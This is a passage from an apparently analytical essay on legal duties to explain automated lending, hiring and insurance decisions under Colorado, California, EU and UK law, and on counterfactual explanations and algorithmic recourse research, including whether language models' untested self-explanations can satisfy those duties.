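| The decision, and the roles of the system and any human reviewers | The decision, by implication, but not the roles |
| Specific principal reasons | A specific factor, but not the principal one |
| An accurate description of those reasons | A true counterfactual that would be inaccurate as the reason |
| Any inference behind a principal reason, and the data behind the inference | Neither the inference nor the gap |
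| Any score behind a principal reason, and the data behind the score | Neither the 61 nor the data behind it |
| Any personal data that caused an automatic refusal | No indication of whether one fact was enough |
| Any missing information that caused the refusal | No indication of whether the file was incomplete |

Specificity is the easiest requirement to meet. The draft accepts a statement that the outcome was based on the applicant's "credit score and length of employment", so "management experience" would be specific enough if it were the principal reason. The counterfactual also gives an amount, which neither the draft nor Regulation B requires.

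That extra detail could be valuable. In one of the draft's examples, an employer does not promote a software developer. The sample disclosure lists her performance scores over six years and her result on a technical assessment as the principal reasons. This tells her what the employer considered, but not which scores were too low or by how much. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the researcher Kerry Thornhill filed in October, argues that people need to be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong. A valid counterfactual such as "Ten more points on the technical assessment would have changed the recommendation" would give the developer something definite to check.

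The rule on inferences is harder to satisfy, even when a counterfactual names the right fact. "Without the four-year gap, you would have got an interview" would identify the data that hurt the Denver applicant, but would not tell her that the model had inferred she was likely to leave. She could easily answer that inference if she had spent those years finishing a degree, but she would have to know about it first. In the draft's own example, an employer infers an applicant's socioeconomic status from her location and employment history, and must disclose both the inference and the data behind it.

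Scores are simpler, because a program can insert the number into the letter. According to Crenshaw, the October draft also treats final scores, recommendations and inferences as personal data that a person can request. He objects that a disclosed score could help someone reverse-engineer a model. A valid counterfactual probably reveals more, because it shows a change in the facts that would alter the decision, and someone who collected many could map part of the decision boundary. A deployer that withholds a score for this reason would struggle to justify providing detailed counterfactuals.

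Automatic refusals also need a separate explanation. In one of the draft's examples, a credit score of 580 leads to automatic denial. The counterfactual "With a score of 640, you would have been approved" might be valid, but the applicant could reasonably think a higher income would also have worked. The deployer has to tell her that the score alone ruled her out.

A counterfactual can present missing information as a missing qualification. The Denver applicant may already have the two extra years of management experience but have left the dates off her résumé. A model that sees only the résumé could treat the undocumented years as years she did not work. Its counterfactual would then advise her to gain experience she already has, when she only needed to supply the dates. If the missing dates caused the rejection, the rule on missing information requires the employer to tell her so and specify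 what it needs. The draft gives the example of a request for five years of employment history and all active professional licences.

This disclosure is the closest the draft comes to requiring recourse. The deployer must list the information it would need to make a decision, but that decision could still be a refusal. The deployer does not have to accept the new information unless the person requests human review.

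### When the deployer cannot explain the model

Under the August draft, a deployer also fails to comply if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons why its system influenced the decision, or how the system used the person's data. The CFPB took much the same position on opaque lending models in a 2022 circular that it later withdrew, but Colorado put the position into draft rules and extended it beyond credit.

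It is not entirely clear how this applies to an employer whose only evidence is the model's own account. If the account happens to be correct, the employer could argue that an accurate explanation is enough. But the draft refers to being *able* to explain accurately, which suggests that a correct guess is not enough. The second reading seems better, because the draft separately requires the stated reasons to be accurate. On that reading, the employer needs some evidence that the model's accounts are reliable, or another way to find the reasons.

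Fisher Phillips concludes that employers will not be able to use a hiring tool if its vendor cannot supply the principal reasons for an individual result. The Act requires developers to give deployers, such as employers, the information they reasonably need for their disclosures, and to notify deployers if they withhold any of it. Under the August draft, developers should also include instructions, "as appropriate", for finding the main factors behind a particular output. An instruction to ask the model would be of little use unless the developer had tested the answers.

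An employer that adapts a general-purpose chatbot may get less documentation from the developer. The Act's documentation duties cover a deployer's use only if someone marketed, configured, contracted or licensed the system for consequential decisions, or supplied it for them in a similar way. A company that offers a general chatbot and prohibits such uses may not have to give the employer any documentation. The employer would still have to describe the decision and the model's role. The Act allows for information the deployer never received from the developer only in the additional details a person can request, such as the model's version.

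A deployer can include a counterfactual as extra information. Rule 6.8 of the August draft permits additional material that helps a person understand how the system was used. Its example is a list of the five most common outputs and the percentage of people who received each. The Denver employer could disclose the score and the inference about the employment gap, and add that the model scored the application 72 when rerun with two more years of management experience.

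The added sentence would still have to be true, because Rule 3.2 says all required disclosures and communications must be accurate and not misleading. Like a lender, the employer should also keep the advice separate from the principal reason.

### Exceptions for drafting tools, lenders and insurers

The Act excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review. It also treats communicating a decision as a routine process, as long as this does not materially influence the decision. A language model that only turns a scoring model's results into a letter would therefore probably fall outside the Act, but the Act would still cover the scoring model, and the letter about its decision must still be accurate.

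A summarising tool can lose the exclusion if it does more than summarise. A memo that lists an applicant's previous jobs seems to stay within the exclusion. If the model adds that she "may lack leadership potential", that is an inference, and the Act applies if it materially influences the recruiter.

To avoid duplicate letters, the Act lets a lender use its federal credit notice if that notice also meets Colorado's requirements. Under the August draft, the lender must add Colorado's information about the system and the applicant's rights, and send the notice within 30 days of the decision. The draft does not require a second statement of principal reasons, so the lender in the earlier example could keep "length of employment" as its reason and add the Colorado material.

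AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, described pairing the federal notice with a separate Colorado disclosure as the least burdensome option. But lenders would still have to draft the disclosure, build it into their systems and train staff, possibly in less than two months. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reported that banks will have to show customers all the data AI used to deny a loan or a new account. Federal credit notices contain less than that.

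The exception does not cover a lender's decision if the lender sends no federal notice. The August draft gives the example of a bank that sends a credit card debt to collections after a system infers that the customer is unlikely to repay. The bank has to disclose that inference and the data behind it. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, had asked the Department to exclude servicing and collections, but the adopted rules expressly include both.

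The August draft extends the lenders' exception to employers, although Colorado's statutory exception mentions only creditors and did not require the Department to do this. In the draft's example, an employer's system uses consumer reports to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interviews. The employer sends the other 77 notices under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and adds the information Colorado requires about the system and their rights. This is sufficient under the draft, even though the federal notice gives no reasons. Oddly, those 77 people would have no right to the principal reasons, while applicants to an employer that used only its own records would have that right. If courts accepted the theory in the Eightfold suit, more employers could rely on the exception.

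The Act covers insurance, with an exception for insurers subject to section 10-3-1104.9 of Colorado's statutes. That 2021 section restricts unfair discrimination through outside consumer data, algorithms and predictive models. It mainly covers how insurers test and manage their models, so it is not a substitute for giving a refused customer reasons. Because of the exception, the August draft's insurance example concerns a provider "that is subject to" the Act. The provider's claims administrator uses a system to deny a home insurance claim, and the provider must disclose both the customer's claim history and the inferences drawn from her location.

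### California's narrower scope

California's regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or the personal data of 100,000 consumers or households (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The regulations cover lending and hiring but not insurance.

They also apply only if a system substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The same arrangement could still fall under Colorado's Act if the output affected the result.

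A person covered by the California regulations can ask how the system processed her information, including its parameters and its specific output, and how the business used that output. A counterfactual would be a poor answer because it describes what a different input would have produced, not how the system processed hers. The regulations also generally require businesses to offer either an alternative to the automated process or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Hiring systems that only assess whether someone can do the job are exempt from this requirement if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. An applicant rejected by such a system could still request the information about its logic.

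## The right to an explanation in EU and UK law

California's rules apply only when a system replaces human judgement, and the main European right has a similar limit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions by lenders, employers and insurers. The GDPR doesn't require principal reasons, and the EU's highest court has said it may be enough to tell someone how different data would have changed the result. True counterfactuals therefore have better legal support in the EU than in the US.

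Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) lets that person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, as well as the decision's significance and expected consequences. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how someone's data is used, usually the deployer. Unlike a US lender, the controller can wait for the person to request an individual explanation, and then normally has a month to reply.

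### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 allows fully automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on her explicit consent. When a firm relies on contractual necessity or consent, it must at least let her ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as data about health or trade union membership. A fully automated decision can rest on such data only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest. This matters for language models because they read free text, which can contain sensitive data. If a résumé says that illness caused a gap in employment, the counterfactual "Without the year of sick leave, you would have got an interview" may be evidence that the employer broke this rule. The employer could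 hide the problem by giving a different true counterfactual, such as one about experience.

The leading case on what counts as a decision is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) and usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for her data, it gave her her score and outlined its methods, but refused to reveal what went into the score or how it weighted each element, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

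The CJEU rejected that last argument. Article 22 applies only to a decision that is made solely by automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

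Otherwise, perhaps nobody would have had to explain the score. The agency could have said that it made no decision, and the bank usually would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that uses a language model to assess applicants and sells its recommendations to lenders. If the lenders nearly always follow the recommendations, the company may have to explain them itself, at least if it acts as a controller. If a vendor only runs its model on a lender's instructions, the lender would normally have to give the explanation.

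How far SCHUFA applies is less clear when one lender both runs the model and employs the loan officer. The gap in protection that worried the court is smaller here, because the lender is responsible for both steps. But European data protection authorities advise that token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22, so a lender could not avoid the article by having an officer approve every recommendation unread. If the officer assesses the application herself and sometimes overrules the model, the decision is probably hers, in which case Article 15(1)(h) gives the applicant no right to an explanation of it.

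### An explanation that did not match the result

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not be relied on to pay.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment of CK. The agency had given her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, and it went to court arguing that trade secrecy protected anything more. In 2019 an Austrian court found the information she had received insufficient. The agency still provided nothing more, Vienna's city council refused to enforce the ruling, and CK challenged that refusal in court.

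The court hearing that case noticed that the information the agency had given CK, including the score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, even though the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

The court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least the personal data that went into each factor, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data would have received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check its explanation. The Austrian court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

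The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a person a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and of its result. It did not go through the expert's list item by item. The explanation must concisely and intelligibly describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and let her understand which of her data the system used. The main purpose is to let her exercise her rights under Article 22 to respond to the decision and contest it. The court reasoned that these rights would not fully protect people who could not understand the reasons for a decision.

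The court's ruling went further than many people had expected. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), an article on the AI Act published the same year, still describes the GDPR as mainly granting rights to information, without a substantive right to a detailed explanation. The ruling is closer to that view than it sounds, because the court also limited what counts as an explanation. Neither a complex formula alone nor a full description of every step is enough, since neither is concise and intelligible. A lender that sent an applicant a language model's billions of parameters would disclose the whole calculation without explaining the decision.

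A controller is not excused from explaining a decision because the model behind it is complex. *The Right to Explanation* reports scholars' doubts about whether anyone can explain the workings of complex models in terms people understand. Language models have made it much easier to produce a clear explanation, because they write clearly about almost anything, but they have not made it equally easy to establish that the explanation is correct.

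### The passage that supports counterfactuals

According to paragraph 62 of the judgment, the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK "the extent to which a variation" in the data the system took into account would have changed the outcome.

This describes a counterfactual explanation, close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed eight years earlier. Such an explanation also fits the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest decisions, not necessarily to help them get a different one. The expert gave CK's date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind her score. Learning that she would have passed if she had been ten years older would have given her a strong reason to object, even though she could not change her age.

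The passage is narrower than a general approval of counterfactuals. The CJEU left the finding to the Austrian court, limited its remark to profiling like that in the case, and did not repeat the remark in its formal ruling. "Transparent and intelligible" also describes how clear an explanation is, so the controller must still meet the separate requirement to describe what it "actually applied".

The wording also suggests that an explanation needs more than one isolated sentence. "The extent to which a variation" in the data would matter is naturally read as covering the various data the system took into account. In the worked example, the lender could write, "You would have passed with monthly debt payments of $1,100, an income of $50,000 or 1.5 years in your job." This would probably be a good explanation under paragraph 62, because it tells the applicant which three facts the formula used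 and how far she was from passing on each.

The same sentence would not meet the US duty, because it doesn't identify length of employment as the principal reason. A US notice could lawfully give "length of employment" as a reason, but a European applicant would not learn from it that the formula also used her income and debts.

The expert's intervals show how easily such a statement could be wrong. Suppose the lender awarded 4 points for less than two years in the job and 12 points for two to four years. Then 1.5 years would leave the applicant's score at 28, and she would need two years, which would raise it to 36. Someone who knew only that longer employment raised the score could not have told her that she needed two years.

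Even listing the data that a language model took into account is hard. A formula may have only three inputs, but a résumé may contain hundreds of facts, and the model receives all of them. The deployer could not report the effect of varying each one in a concise letter, so it would need to know which facts mattered in order to select them.

### Whether an untested statement is enough

Suppose a lender uses a language model to refuse an applicant, then asks the model what would have changed the result. The model's answer is that she would have been approved with debt payments of $1,100. The lender sends her this answer without rerunning her application with that figure.

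If the model would still have refused her at $1,100, the explanation is false and falls outside paragraph 62, which concerns changes that would have led to a different result. The lender would be in much the same position as Dun & Bradstreet, which gave CK an account that did not match what its system had done. The CJEU did not accept that account as an explanation. It held that the agency had to explain the procedure behind the actual result, and that CK was entitled to understand, among other things, the difference between that result and the one the agency had told her.

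If the model's answer happens to be true, the lender could argue that the applicant received accurate information and that the GDPR does not prescribe how to produce it. But controllers must also be able to demonstrate that they comply with the GDPR's principles, which include transparency. The CJEU repeated this accountability requirement in SCHUFA. A lender whose only evidence is the model's own statement cannot show an authority how it knew the answer was true.

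An untested statement therefore probably does not satisfy the duty to explain, even when it is correct, because the lender cannot show that it describes what the system did. The CJEU has not said this about language models specifically. A lender with good evidence that its model's statements are generally reliable would have a better case than one that had never checked.

A statement that passes testing may still not satisfy the duty to explain. In the earlier postcode example, the statement about debt payments is valid and could meet the wording of paragraph 62, but it omits the postcode, which is part of the procedure "actually applied". Since the court based the right on people's ability to contest decisions, the omission should count against the lender.

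The applicant can rarely discover any of this herself. The Austrian court had asked whether the explanation must let a person check that it is accurate, and the CJEU did not require the expert's list of other people's scores. The CJEU pointed out that she can obtain her own data under another part of Article 15. That helps her find errors in the file but not in the explanation. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, so an authority could ask to see any tests behind a counterfactual.

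### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to data if access would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket rule. A controller that considers information secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data.

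A lender that sends counterfactuals will seldom need this procedure, since a few altered cases reveal much less than a formula. It would be more relevant if the applicant disputed the explanation, because the lender might then have to show a court the instructions it gave the model, or records of reruns, even if the applicant never saw them. If an outside developer held the relevant information, the lender would need a contractual right to obtain it, because it could not use information it had not seen to describe its own decision procedure.

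### Pending changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the first compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped the changes to the article's structure.

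The Council agreed its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the Council would negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission. The EU had therefore not changed Article 22 at that point, and SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet still rested on the text in force.

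### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which applies even if the decision is not fully automated. *Article 86*, as published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets a person obtain an explanation if a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

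Annex III lists the high-risk uses. They include evaluating people's creditworthiness and setting their credit scores, though the leasing industry association Leaseurope notes that detecting financial fraud is excluded. The list also covers recruitment, such as filtering applications and evaluating candidates, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. It doesn't cover home or car insurance, so a customer refused either by means of a model would have to rely on the GDPR.

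Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines on the list of high-risk systems, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. A recruiter who reads a language model's assessment and then makes up her own mind may therefore be outside Article 22 of the GDPR but within Article 86 of the AI Act. Some systems are exempt from the high-risk category if they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A model that turns a finished decision into a letter might qualify for this exemption, but one that evaluates the applicant would not.

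Under Article 86, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A counterfactual does not describe the system's role. It may identify one of the main elements, but if a recruiter made the decision, it leaves out her own reasons. In this respect Article 86 is closer to the US and Colorado rules than to paragraph 62.

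Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, published an opinion arguing that Article 86 adds little now that the CJEU has read Article 22 broadly. That seems right for fully automated refusals and for scores that lenders nearly always follow. It is less convincing where a person makes the decision with a model's help, which the surveys suggest is more common in banking. The boundary between the two rights is not fully settled. *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* (2025) examines whether Article 86 covers both fully and partly automated decisions. The article's wording seems to cover both, except where other EU law already provides the same right.

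Little guidance exists on what a good explanation would contain. The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs notes in a manual for businesses that Article 86 gives no detailed instructions. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. The CJEU used much the same test in Dun & Bradstreet, so courts may well borrow its reasoning, including the requirement that the explanation describe what actually happened.

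It is also uncertain whether Article 86 applies yet. Before the 2026 amendments, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave the provision's starting date as 2 August 2026. For systems in Annex III, the amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not postpone, so on a literal reading the right has applied since 2 August 2026.

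However, the postponed sections also contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. A deployer could therefore argue that the right doesn't apply to any system in Annex III until December 2027, because none will legally be high-risk before then.

The reasons for the delay somewhat support the literal reading. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original date would have raised the cost of complying with the postponed sections, but a lender does not need a technical standard to explain a refusal. However, the exception for narrow and preparatory tasks was also postponed. If Article 86 applied without it, the right would cover more systems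 now than after December 2027, which the legislators are unlikely to have intended. This makes the later date somewhat more plausible, but a deployer that relies on it is taking a risk.

### Consumer credit

Lenders have a further duty under the new Consumer Credit Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023). Member states had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. The directive excludes mortgages, so it matters mainly for personal loans, credit cards and similar products.

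Article 18 of the directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, a much lower threshold than the GDPR's "solely". It covers lenders that use a scoring model and then have an officer decide, as well as lenders whose officers read a language model's recommendation.

If the lender rejects the application, it must tell the consumer without delay. If the assessment used automated processing, the lender must also tell her this, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision. On request, she can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

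A counterfactual could explain part of the effect on the decision, but it would not cover the risks of the processing. A more basic problem with having the model write the explanation is that the directive lists the explanation as part of the consumer's right to "human intervention". An automatic message from the model used to refuse credit hardly seems to count. An employee could use the model's output as a draft, but would have to understand the assessment well enough to take responsibility for it, and to change the result if the consumer's objections were good.

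The directive also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances, and bars them from using sensitive data or treating social networks as an outside source of information. If a counterfactual such as "With fewer posts about gambling, you would have been approved" were true, it would show that the lender had probably broken the law. Lenders must document their assessment procedures and the information they use, so a reviewer can compare those records with the model's account.

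### The UK after the 2025 Act

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Firms can now make significant automated decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions, provided they offer certain safeguards. A prohibition similar to the old one remains for decisions that use sensitive data.

The new text counts a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. This makes it harder for a lender to show meaningful involvement by relying on an officer who only confirms a model's recommendation.

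Article 22C requires the firm to give the person information about the decision and to let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It does not mention reasons or an explanation, so a lender might argue that a single counterfactual is enough "information about the decision". But the UK also kept the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, and the principle that a controller must be able to demonstrate compliance. An untested statement by a model has the same weakness in the UK as in the EU.

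British courts are not bound by CJEU judgments made after the end of 2020, though they may take them into account. SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet were both decided after that date, so British courts are free to read these provisions differently. A London lender could still cite paragraph 62 to support sending counterfactuals, and a refused applicant could cite "actually applied" against a counterfactual the lender had never tested.

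## When acting on a counterfactual changes the decision

A counterfactual that could satisfy a European court may still be bad advice. In the worked example, the applicant would have passed with an income of $50,000 and the same one year in her job. If she takes a new job at $50,000 and reapplies, her time in the job drops to zero and she scores 50 + 0 − 24 = 26, lower than her original 28. If she had stayed in her old job for another six months, she would have scored 30 and passed.

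Computer scientists study this problem under the name algorithmic recourse. Taken together, their work suggests that advice is useful only if:

- the applicant can make the change, at a cost she is willing to bear
- the change has no side effects that cancel it out
- the lender applies the same standard when she reapplies
- the change deals with every ground for the refusal

### Searching for the nearest approval

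Wachter and colleagues meant counterfactuals to help people alter the next decision as well as understand and contest the last one. Their method of computing them is still the starting point for later work. It looks for the altered case *x′* that minimises this expression:

*λ* × (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the real application, *f*(*x′*) is the model's score for the altered application *x′*, and *y′* is the target score, such as 30. The squared term penalizes missing the target, and *d* penalizes changing the application. The number *λ* sets how much a miss matters compared with a change. A program solves for *x′*, raises *λ* and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. With a small *λ*, the solution might be debt payments of $1,150 and a score of 29. As *λ* grows, the penalty for that one-point miss outweighs the penalty for changing the application further.

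To calculate *d*, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each fact by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ on that fact, and adding up the results. Suppose the deviations are $10,000 for income, two years for time in the job and $400 for debt payments. The three changes in the worked example then have distances of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.25, so the nearest counterfactual is the one about income. If another lender's customers vary twice as much in how long they keep a job, the same formula gives the same applicant a distance of 0.125 for time in the job, and that counterfactual becomes the nearest. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) calls this kind of scaling somewhat arbitrary because it reflects the lender's data and not how difficult a change would be for the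 applicant.

The expression also does not limit counterfactuals to changes that are possible. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a model that predicted law students' first-year grades partly from race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. The first results included race values of 0.3 and −1. After they restricted race to 0 or 1, one result was that a Black student would have had an average predicted grade if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 on the entrance exam. That is useless as advice, but it is good evidence that the model treated the student differently because of race. They add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

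### Changes the applicant can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, deal with impossible changes by searching over actions. Their program looks for the action *a* with the lowest cost(*a*; *x*) such that the model approves *x* + *a* and *a* belongs to *A*(*x*), the set of actions open to this person. That set can include gaining a doctorate or closing two credit cards, but not getting younger, losing a doctorate or closing half a credit card.

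For models that add up weighted factors, as the worked example does, their program either finds the easiest action or proves that none exists. Wachter and colleagues' search can't prove that no action exists, because it can miss one that does. A language model's answer to "What should I change?" can't prove it either.

Whether any useful advice exists depends heavily on how the lender built its model. Ustun and colleagues trained several versions of a credit model on data about 30,000 people. The versions were almost equally accurate, but some gave everyone a way to be approved and others left some people with none. They traced the problem to an input that recorded whether someone had *ever* defaulted on a loan, and suggested recording only recent defaults.

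In another test, they left people under 35 out of the training data to mimic lenders, who often lack records on young adults. They then measured how far applicants had to move in the population's ranking on a given fact to be approved. Under this model, the median young applicant with a way to be approved had to move at least 66 percentile points on at least one fact, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone. A lender using such a model could explain its denials well and still have little practical help to offer those applicants.

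These methods need adapting when a language model makes the decision. Wachter and colleagues' search uses the model's gradients, which show how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. A lender that rents a model from a developer usually can't get these gradients. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a search that needs only the model's outputs. It works on language models that classify applicants by following examples in the prompt, and it found recourse of similar quality to existing methods with fewer runs of the model. The counterfactual comes from this outside search, so it is not self-generated.

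### Side effects

The job change failed because the counterfactual treated facts as independent. Wachter and colleagues made this assumption knowingly. They reasoned that it is sensible when someone is checking her file for errors, and that an accurate causal model would be extremely hard to build and explain to the public. They also acknowledged that changing careers could undermine advice about income.

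*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows that ignoring how a change in one fact affects others can make advice too demanding as well as ineffective. For example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. A counterfactual that changes only one of these figures would require a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people in her position save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 would be enough, because her savings would also rise to $28,000.

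The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out what is particular to her. Her savings are 30% of $75,000, or $22,500, plus another $2,500.
2. Apply the action, which sets her salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. Her savings become $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and her total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

Karimi and colleagues search for the action that takes the least effort and leads to approval after the third step. They prove that advice taken directly from a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if none of the person's other facts depend on the ones she changes. They tested their method on 50 refused people in a German credit dataset. Advice that ignored side effects required 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another. For example, following it would have meant a six-year wait for a 32-year-old man who could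 instead have waited one year and asked to borrow $800 less. Their method can never do worse on this measure, because it minimises effort under the same causal assumptions used to score it. The percentages therefore show how large the difference can be if those assumptions are right.

A job change is a slightly different problem, because one action alters two facts at once. Barocas and colleagues use this very case, and Karimi and colleagues cite it as something for later work to handle. For the lender in the worked example, it is enough to list actions instead of facts:

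| What the applicant does | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes a new job at $50,000 | 50 + 0 − 24 | 26 |
| Takes a new job at $54,000 | 54 + 0 − 24 | 30 |
| Waits six months | 48 + 6 − 24 | 30 |
| Waits three months and gets a $1,000 raise | 49 + 5 − 24 | 30 |

If she changes jobs, she needs three times the raise in the original counterfactual. If she stays, half the original raise is enough after three months.

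The lender doesn't need statistics to know that a new job resets her time in the job. Other effects are harder to predict, such as how much of a raise she would save. According to a summary in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers have proved that recourse cannot be guaranteed without a full causal model, although knowing which facts affect which can be enough to make success likely.

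A partial remedy is to tell the applicant what must stay the same. If a letter mentions only income, she may not know that time in the job counts. Ustun and colleagues suggest listing the undisclosed facts she should not change. Here the lender would only have to add "provided you stay in your current job".

### Advice that expires

Suppose the applicant instead cuts her debt payments to $1,100, as the counterfactual suggested, but the lender meanwhile raises the pass mark to 32. She reapplies with 48 + 4 − 22 = 30 points and is refused. If the cut took her six months, the extra time in the job would happen to bring her to 32, and she would pass.

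Minimal counterfactuals are especially fragile. All three in the worked example lead to a score of exactly 30, so any increase in the pass mark would make all of them fail. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) prove more generally, under simplifying assumptions, that the less the advice requires people to change, the more likely a model update is to invalidate it, because small changes leave them close to the decision boundary.

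They also tested for the problem on data from credit, education and criminal justice. They trained a model, generated advice for the people it refused, and trained a second model in the same way on data that was newer, corrected or from another place. Then they counted how often the second model would still refuse people who had followed the old advice. All three kinds of change could invalidate advice, including advice from causal methods.

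In the simple case of a linear model whose boundary shifts by a distance *δ* without tilting, they derive that the share of advice that fails is 1 − e^(−*ρδ*), where 1/*ρ* is the average distance by which the advice cleared the old boundary. A shift of a tenth of that distance would invalidate about 10% of the advice, and a shift equal to it about 63%. These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not estimates for real lenders. A lender could measure its own rate with little extra work by keeping the altered cases on which its letters based their advice and running them through each new model.

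*Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) cites earlier findings that advice may fail after even a small model update, such as retraining from a different random starting point or with a single training record left out.

One response is to aim further past the boundary. In *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) propose a method called ROAR, which searches for advice that would still work after the worst model change within a chosen range. Following this advice takes more effort, though they prove a limit on how much more. To be safe against a pass mark of 32, the applicant would need debt payments of $1,000, an income of $52,000 or two years in the job. Each change is twice as large as before, so if the pass mark stays at 30, half of her effort will have been unnecessary.

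Advice can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) defines advice as performatively valid if it still works after applicants have followed it and the lender has retrained its model on the results. Suppose many refused applicants reduce their monthly payments by spreading the same debt over more years. Their scores rise, but they are no more likely to repay. The lender's next model would probably give less weight to monthly payments, and later applicants who followed the same advice would be refused. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes this result as "moving goalposts". Ustun and colleagues point out that such advice can also hurt the people it works for, by getting them loans they cannot repay. Advice that improves someone's ability to repay avoids both problems, but the lender can identify it only by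 knowing what causes repayment, not just what predicts it.

A lender could also solve the problem by promising to honor its counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues suggest that firms could agree by contract to approve anyone who meets the terms of a counterfactual within a set period. Barocas and colleagues attribute to them the stronger view that the law should treat every counterfactual as a promise. A dated offer, such as "valid for six months if nothing else in your application gets worse", would give the applicant more certainty than any robust search. But the lender would bear the risk that the economy changes in the meantime, so I expect most lenders would avoid making such an offer. Relying on advice that turns out to be false raises a question of liability.

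### Refusals with several grounds

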